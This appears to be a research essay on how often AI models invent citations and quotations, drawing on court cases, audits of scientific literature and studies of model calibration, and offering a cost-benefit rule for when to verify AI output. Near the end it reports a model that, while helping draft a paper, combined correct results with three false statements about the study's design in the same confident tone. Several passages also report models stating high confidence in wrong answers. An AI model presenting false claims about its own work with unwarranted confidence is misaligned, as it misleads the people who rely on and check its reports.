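*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, which gives a rate of one in 41,000. But nobody knows how many of those lawsuits involved AI, and Clio acknowledges that some errors went unnoticed. If, for example, a tenth of the lawsuits included an AI-assisted filing and courts recorded one confabulation in twenty, the rate among AI-assisted lawsuits would be about one in 210, which is 200 times as high.

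Detection is also uneven. A federal judge in Laredo, whose court is one of the busiest in the United States, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain. Many lower courts there don't publish their decisions, so Lee thinks the list may be only a small part of the total, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

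Courts can confirm that a citation is fake without establishing that AI produced it. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts flagged 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 74% of the decisions. A database of AI confabulations will miss some cases if it excludes the remaining decisions, but it may count citations invented by people if it includes them.

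Growth in recorded cases is therefore hard to interpret. The number depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain a confabulation, how often the filer misses it, and how often someone else catches it and a court writes about it. If AI use doubles, models confabulate half as often, and opponents become twice as likely to check, the number of recorded cases will double even though the number of filings with confabulations stays the same.

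### Three invented quotations

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes one failure in unusual detail. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences in Kentucky and was appealing against a finding that he had played a leading role, which counted towards a longer sentence. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, to create a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours before filing it, and later prepared a reply brief the same way.

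The main brief contained three invented quotations, each attributed to a real source. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to earlier decisions of the same appeals court. In one of those decisions, the court had upheld a similar finding, but the brief described the finding as reversed. The brief quoted the other decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. In fact, the defendant had conceded being a supervisor, and the court had ruled for the defendant on an unrelated point about counting.

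The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then looked up the quotations and found the errors. They ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how they were checked. The lawyer, who had never been disciplined in a 40-year career, admitted failing to verify the draft.

The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered a new lawyer to write new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

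Checking that the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong with this brief. CoCounsel is a legal tool, not a general chatbot, and the judges warned that tools from trusted legal publishers can produce errors too, citing the Stanford audit of such tools. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), fined a lawyer $2,500 over an unverified AI-drafted brief. The court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These take longer to find than an invented case, so a shift towards them could reduce the number of recorded incidents even if the number of errors stayed the same.

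### Checks that nobody made

A government lawyer with a 30-year career also missed errors after using AI in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The lawyer testified to having accidentally saved another document over a draft, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. The lawyer didn't go back to verify the quotations, and the plaintiff spotted the errors.

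The lawyer first blamed a clerical mistake and admitted using AI only when the judge went through the errors one by one. The court issued a public reprimand, and would have imposed a harsher penalty if the lawyer had not already lost their job. It also found that the brief's legal arguments were valid, so some of the invented quotations supported true claims.

In England, a senior prosecutor relied on a non-existent case, *R v J*, in the written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor later claimed to have meant a real decision from 2009. The judges called the explanation unsatisfactory but upheld the decision to prosecute. They didn't establish where the citation came from, but according to Закон і Бізнес, it came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search. If so, the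 prosecutor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot.

In both American cases, anyone who opened the cited sources and searched for the quotations would have found the problem within minutes. The lawyers didn't check, whereas in the experiments the bigger problem seemed to be that people couldn't see the errors. The court cases don't contradict that finding, because courts mostly record errors that someone can prove by opening a source. If a lawyer reads a real judgment and still accepts a model's subtly wrong account of it, the result looks like an ordinary bad argument and probably never enters the database.

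### Invented references in published papers

Researchers can search the scientific literature far more systematically, because most references are supposed to lead to an indexed publication. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. A program looked up each reference's DOI or PubMed number and, if the result didn't match the reference, searched for the title in scholarly databases. After further screening, including manual checks, the team counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find the title anywhere.

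The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it could verify, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers containing them rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, Retraction Watch reports in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Unlike the court database, the audit applied the same method to every year, so more searching can't explain the roughly tenfold rise. Greater use of AI could explain it, even if each new model invents fewer references.

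Other counts are higher. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, had an AI tool rank more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists at *Nature* checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65, about 1.6% of the full set, cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist. If that percentage held for all 7 million or so publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. A few hundred lower-ranked publications had also raised some suspicion, so the true share could be higher.

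The company GPTZero used a similar tool to scan 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had staff check the results. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, which *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three language-technology conferences and found nearly 300 papers with invented references from 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference.

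| Publications | Share with at least one invented or untraceable reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2025 (Retraction Watch) | 0.2% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (Retraction Watch) | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2025 (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*) | 1.1% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 (Naddaf and Quill) | At least 1.6% |
| Three language-technology conferences, 2025 (Sakai and colleagues) | 2.6% |

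Yin's team used a different method to estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025. It measured the share of references with untraceable titles before chatbots became common, treated that as the normal level of mistakes and database gaps, and attributed the later increase to AI. In the four collections it studied, the share of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points. Even the smallest increase is about nine times the biomedical audit's figure for 2025.

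Topaz and colleagues probably undercounted invented references. They had to leave more than a fifth of the references in the papers they examined unverified, and those without an identifier may well include many of the invented ones. Yin's team included references without identifiers but may have overcounted, because its estimate would also include any rise in untraceable titles that had another cause. Its total assumes that the trend up to August 2025 continued to the end of the year.

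### False alarms

Faulty software can also make real references look invented. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), researchers withdrew their earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved. Their program had attached stray text to DOIs, dropped the spaces from titles and treated fragments of tables as references.

Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems. The test was small, but as with automated graders, false alarms far outnumber correct warnings when errors are rare. If 1% of references were invented and RefChecker performed as it did in the test, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

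Careful counts therefore depend on people checking the software's results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented. At the SIGCSE TS conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Reviewers, editors and corrections

Three to five expert reviewers had read each NeurIPS paper, so the invented references in the 53 affected papers went through at least 159 reviews. But reviewers mainly judge the research, and probably few looked up the citations. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, another language-technology conference, found citations of non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions.

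Yin's team found higher rates of invented references in papers by one author or a small team, and in papers by authors with fewer earlier publications. Co-authors may catch each other's mistakes, or larger teams may rely less on AI to find references. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking up every one.

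Journal editors may reject the worst manuscripts and leave the reference lists of the others alone. Joe Shockman, whose company makes the tool that *Nature* used, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But when Yin's team followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. These findings can both be true because the team could follow only papers that journals had accepted.

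Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the published papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. One that was corrected was a paper in the *International Dental Journal* on using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic alert that it had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint.

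Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified them all, but that this one had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. If the model had credited an invented author, nobody would have received an alert.

In May 2025, a US presidential commission published a report on children's health that cited studies that do not exist. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. Yin's team cites the report as an example of hallucinated content in government policy, although the White House did not confirm that AI had produced the references. Readers can't tell from a corrected reference list whether anyone rechecked the claims that the invented studies had supported.

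## How an error rate should affect reliance

How much someone should check an answer depends on the error rate, the harm a mistake would do, and the effort a check takes. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes. A lawyer who skips it can lose a job as a result, while a student looking for something to read loses almost nothing by skipping it.

### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from using a wrong claim and c the cost of the check, with L and c in the same unit. Someone who uses the claim unchecked can expect to lose p·L. Someone who checks it pays c for certain, and still loses L if the claim is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. Checking is cheaper when

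p·q·L > c.

Dividing by q·L gives a break-even error rate, c/(q·L), above which checking pays. (The rule assumes that a check never leads anyone to reject a correct claim, and that fixing an error costs nothing once someone has found it.)

Consider three people who use the same model, which gets 5% of claims wrong. A student asks for papers and will open each one anyway, so a bad suggestion wastes about three minutes. A journalist wants to quote a statistic, and a wrong one would cost ten hours in corrections, complaints and misled readers. A lawyer wants to cite a case, and an invented quotation would cost the lawyer, the client and the court 400 hours between them. With these invented figures, the rule gives:

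| Task | Loss (L) | Cost of a check (c) | Chance of catching the error (q) | Expected loss if unchecked (p·L) | Loss avoided by checking (p·q·L) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding papers to read | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 95% | 9 seconds | 9 seconds | 70% |
| Quoting a statistic | 10 hours | 10 minutes | 80% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.1% |
| Citing a case in court | 400 hours | 20 minutes | 90% | 20 hours | 18 hours | 0.09% |

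At a 5% error rate, the student doesn't need to check the suggestions separately, and wouldn't need to even if half of them were invented. The lawyer has to check citations unless fewer than about one in 1,080 is wrong. Ordinary improvements in models could change only the journalist's decision. At a 1% error rate, the journalist could skip the check, because it would take ten minutes and save about five on average.

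After checking, the lawyer would still file a wrong citation about once in 200 times, with an expected loss of two hours per citation. That would justify a second check if it could catch errors the first one missed.

The value of q depends on what the check looks for. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute, but it can't catch an invented quotation like those in *Farris*. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a first automated pass over 9,281 references flagged 49, most of which were real, and missed most of the invented ones. The confirmed inventions combined plausible details, some from real publications, into references to publications that don't exist. Two carried the preprint number of the real paper they distorted, so a reader who looked up the number would have found a similar paper.

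### When an average hides the risk

The p in the rule is the error rate for the claim at hand, which can differ greatly from a published average. Errors are more common on obscure, recent and local questions, such as those about new state voting rules. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, five models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. Obscurity may not explain the whole gap, because more than half of the specialist questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions.

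References show the same pattern. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten mostly small or cheap models produce 69,557 references and searched three databases for them. The share without a close match ranged from 26.6% in language technology and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, which has a smaller presence online. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Many unmatched references were probably real papers with mistakes in the details, so the percentages overstate how often the models invented references. This affects the totals more than the comparison between fields.

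Questions that need several linked look-ups are also risky. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions about them. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models correctly answered 92–100% of questions designed to need two look-ups and 38–71% of those designed to need five. Only seven questions were designed to need five. The automated grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

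A question can also be risky without looking difficult. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because they associate it with short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, four models had error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%.

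A simple example shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions, of which 100 are hard:

| Questions | Number asked | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 25 | 2.8% |
| Hard | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall error rate of 5% is accurate, but very few users get errors at that rate. A schoolteacher who asks about famous battles gets one wrong answer in 36, while a parish historian who asks about nineteenth-century land disputes gets one in four. For the journalist in the earlier example, checking an easy statistic would avoid losing about 13 minutes on average, barely more than the check takes, while checking a hard one would avoid losing two hours.

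The historian may also have a better impression of the model than the teacher, because errors on little-known subjects are harder to notice. If the historian notices one error in ten and the teacher notices every error, the model will seem to be wrong 2.5% of the time to the historian and 2.8% of the time to the teacher. So the error rate someone sees when judging a chatbot on familiar topics doesn't apply when they use it for unfamiliar ones.

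### Hedges and stated confidence

Users could check less if a signal marked the claims most likely to be wrong. One way to test such a signal is to take random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measure how often it identifies the wrong one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Hedges such as "I think" are barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, the models' wording picked out the wrong answer 56% of the time. A signal saves work only if it identifies some claims with an error rate below the break-even rate. Even the answers without a hedge were wrong far more often than the journalist's break-even rate of 2.1%, so a hedge would not change the journalist's decision.

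Asking a model how confident it is doesn't help much by itself. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a model whose average stated confidence was about 93% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong. After special training, 78% of the answers it gave with at least 70% confidence were correct, up from 24%. So developers can make stated confidence much more informative, but a user can't tell from the number whether they have.

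Current models differ widely in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% for nearly all its answers and got about 82% of those right. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. In the full folder, it got 89% right when its confidence was 90% or more, and one out of six right when it was below 60%. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 80%. Accounting for a stricter review of the grading lowers that share to about half.

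*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, so stated confidence has some value. But several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly, so a user would need to know how a particular model performs before relying on its stated confidence.

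Confidence that is too low also leads to unnecessary checking. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) flagged exam answers for review when GPT-6 Luna gave them with less than 90% confidence. Only three of the 37 flagged answers in Spanish and four of the 45 in English were wrong, so a doctor would have rechecked about 12 answers for every error found. That much checking may be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but not for a quiz.

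The same study shows that a model can be poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, but when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right one 81% of the time. A user who knew this could check the answers with the lowest confidence scores first, without taking the scores at face value.

### Agreement between answers

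Another common tactic, asking again to see whether the answer changes, works well for references. Naser asked each model for the same references three times. Of the references that appeared only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Comparing models gave similar results. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited.

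Checking whether repeated answers agree works much less well for other questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students asked OpenAI models hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement runs. These models are older and the questions were exam problems rather than look-ups, but *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found a weak signal on three sets of factual questions, where disagreement between one model's repeated answers pointed to the wrong answer 61–66% of the time.

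The difference probably arises because some questions have more possible wrong answers than others. A model can invent a title in countless ways, so it seldom invents the same one twice. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one of them is often plausible. Many factual questions also have one plausible wrong answer, such as last year's deadline. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but no fewer that they repeated every time. As models improve, then, a model's agreement with itself may become a less useful sign that its answer is right.

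A scholar who filters references by agreement, keeping only repeated titles, will probably lose some obscure but real papers, because the models mostly cited well-known ones. Those obscure papers may be the most valuable finds. Repetition also suggests only that a paper exists, not that it supports the claim it is cited for.

Comparing a model's answer with a stronger model's answer is a better check than asking the same model again. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested small open models on general-knowledge exam questions. Agreement with a stronger model separated right from wrong answers in 61–84% of pairs, compared with 52–74% for a measure based on repeated answers.

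However, different models often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors. Sánchez also found that the six models' failures overlapped more than chance would predict, although the overlap fell by half under revised grading.

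Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and half of each model's errors are shared. They will both be right on 85% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%. When they agree, the chance of an error is 5 in 90, or 5.6%. Asking the second model cuts the risk by less than half, and the journalist would still have to check the statistic.

### A source that opens

A working link is weak evidence for a claim, and missing support is weak evidence against it, since more than half of the correct AI Overviews in Oumi's February test lacked full support. A reader has to open the source and read it to find out whether the claim is right.

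Few people click the links in a chatbot's answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, every link in the chatbot's prepared answers worked, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Most participants who checked the answers ran their own searches. Linking to the exact passage would reduce the effort of checking, c, and make more claims worth checking, but only for readers who click.

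Sánchez calls such links "receipts" and argues that each statement should point to a passage that someone else can inspect. The paper describes a session in which Fable 5, while helping to write it, combined correct tables of results with three false statements about the study's design, all in the same tone. Someone who had checked a few numbers and found them right might well have trusted the rest. This is a single incident, but it shows why one successful check is weak evidence for a different kind of claim in the same answer.

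### How often people misquote sources

A 5% error rate is easier to judge when compared with how often people make mistakes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the sources they cited. It estimated that 16.9% of such statements misrepresented the source in some way and that 8.0% did so seriously. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

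A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. One serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources which never mentioned the condition. Some studies also counted it as an error to cite a review instead of the original research, even if the claim was true. Error rates varied widely between studies, so 16.9% is a rough guide.

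The human figure is fairly compared with tests of whether an AI system's sources support its claims. About one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked such support, which is no worse than the human figure. But the two tests used different subjects and graders, and medical researchers usually summarise harder material than AI Overviews do.

The 16.9% can't be fairly compared with a model's rate of false statements, because a claim can misquote its source and still be true. It also doesn't make invented references acceptable. Those were rare in biomedical papers before the recent rise. People mostly misreport papers that exist, and a reader who opens such a paper can at least correct the mistake.

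### Chatbots against web search

Randomised trials allow a fairer comparison with ordinary search, because both groups can run into errors and both take the same test afterwards. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such trials in the UK with 2,858 participants for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. People researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and their knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

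Taylor and Richey report similar results in *AI chatbots and political learning*, based on two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned about as much as people who used Google and were about as confident in what they had learned.

These results are evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people worse informed than search does. But all these topics, such as crime rates, get plenty of coverage online, so the results don't show that chatbots would also match search on a county's planning rules.

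A language model's accuracy when tested alone can overstate how well people do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people who chose their own sources. Nature Asia reports that in 30 conversations the researchers inspected, participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes misled them. The study tested GPT-4o and two other models from the same period, so newer ones may do better, but its design is still fair because it compares people with a chatbot to people without one.

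### Time saved and time spent checking

Supporters of these tools say they save time, and critics reply that checking the answers uses up the time saved. Yazan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which people needed fewer queries with chatbots and found them more satisfying. In one experiment, people using Bing's chatbot put in less effort and felt more successful than people using its search engine, but performed no differently.

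However, chat isn't always quicker. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) had people look for a live event to attend. Those who had only a chatbot searched for longer and were less satisfied than those who had ordinary filters. They valued the event they chose at $24.97 on average, compared with $27.93 for people with filters and $30.44 for people with both tools. Choosing an event is a matter of taste, so this is weak evidence about factual accuracy, but it suggests that a chatbot may work best alongside a search tool.

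These experiments timed whole searches, so they don't show how long a careful user would spend verifying the result. Most of the evidence on verification time comes from self-reports, such as the survey of scientists.

Whether a model saves time depends heavily on how many of its claims a person intends to use. Suppose an answer with ten claims saves an hour of reading, and each claim takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, so the user loses 40 minutes by using the model. A user who needs only three of the claims, and checks those, still saves half an hour. People who say the model saves them time and people who say it doesn't could therefore both be right about their own work.

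### Who pays for the errors

Users have good reason to tolerate some errors. People already rely on medical articles that misquote one source in six, and on searches that leave them no better informed than a chatbot would. For many questions, the realistic alternative to a doubtful answer is no answer. Someone choosing what to read or settling an argument about a film would waste time by insisting on certainty. Checking every claim would also take attention away from the few that matter.

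That case assumes that the person who skips the check also bears the loss, but often someone else does. John Farris, for instance, had to wait longer because his lawyer did not check a brief. Sánchez points out that in financial and military work, the person who signs the document faces the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model does not. But other people may suffer more than the signer.

The rule shows how this leads to too little checking. In the example of the statistic, a wrong figure wastes ten hours in total. If the journalist loses only 100 minutes of that and readers lose the rest, a check takes the journalist ten minutes and saves them an expected four. A journalist who considers only their own time will skip the check, although it would save an expected 24 minutes across everyone affected. Readers left to check for themselves must each repeat the work, and 30 of them would spend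 five hours on what the journalist could have done in ten minutes.

Tolerating errors is therefore much easier to defend in private research than in work that is published, filed or passed on. Penalties can reduce this difference by shifting some of the loss back to the person who could have prevented it. When the appeals court refused to pay Farris's lawyer, it gave other lawyers more reason to check. Scientific publishing has much weaker incentives. Nearly all of the biomedical papers flagged for fabricated references remained uncorrected, so their authors saved a few minutes each and, in most cases, faced no penalty.
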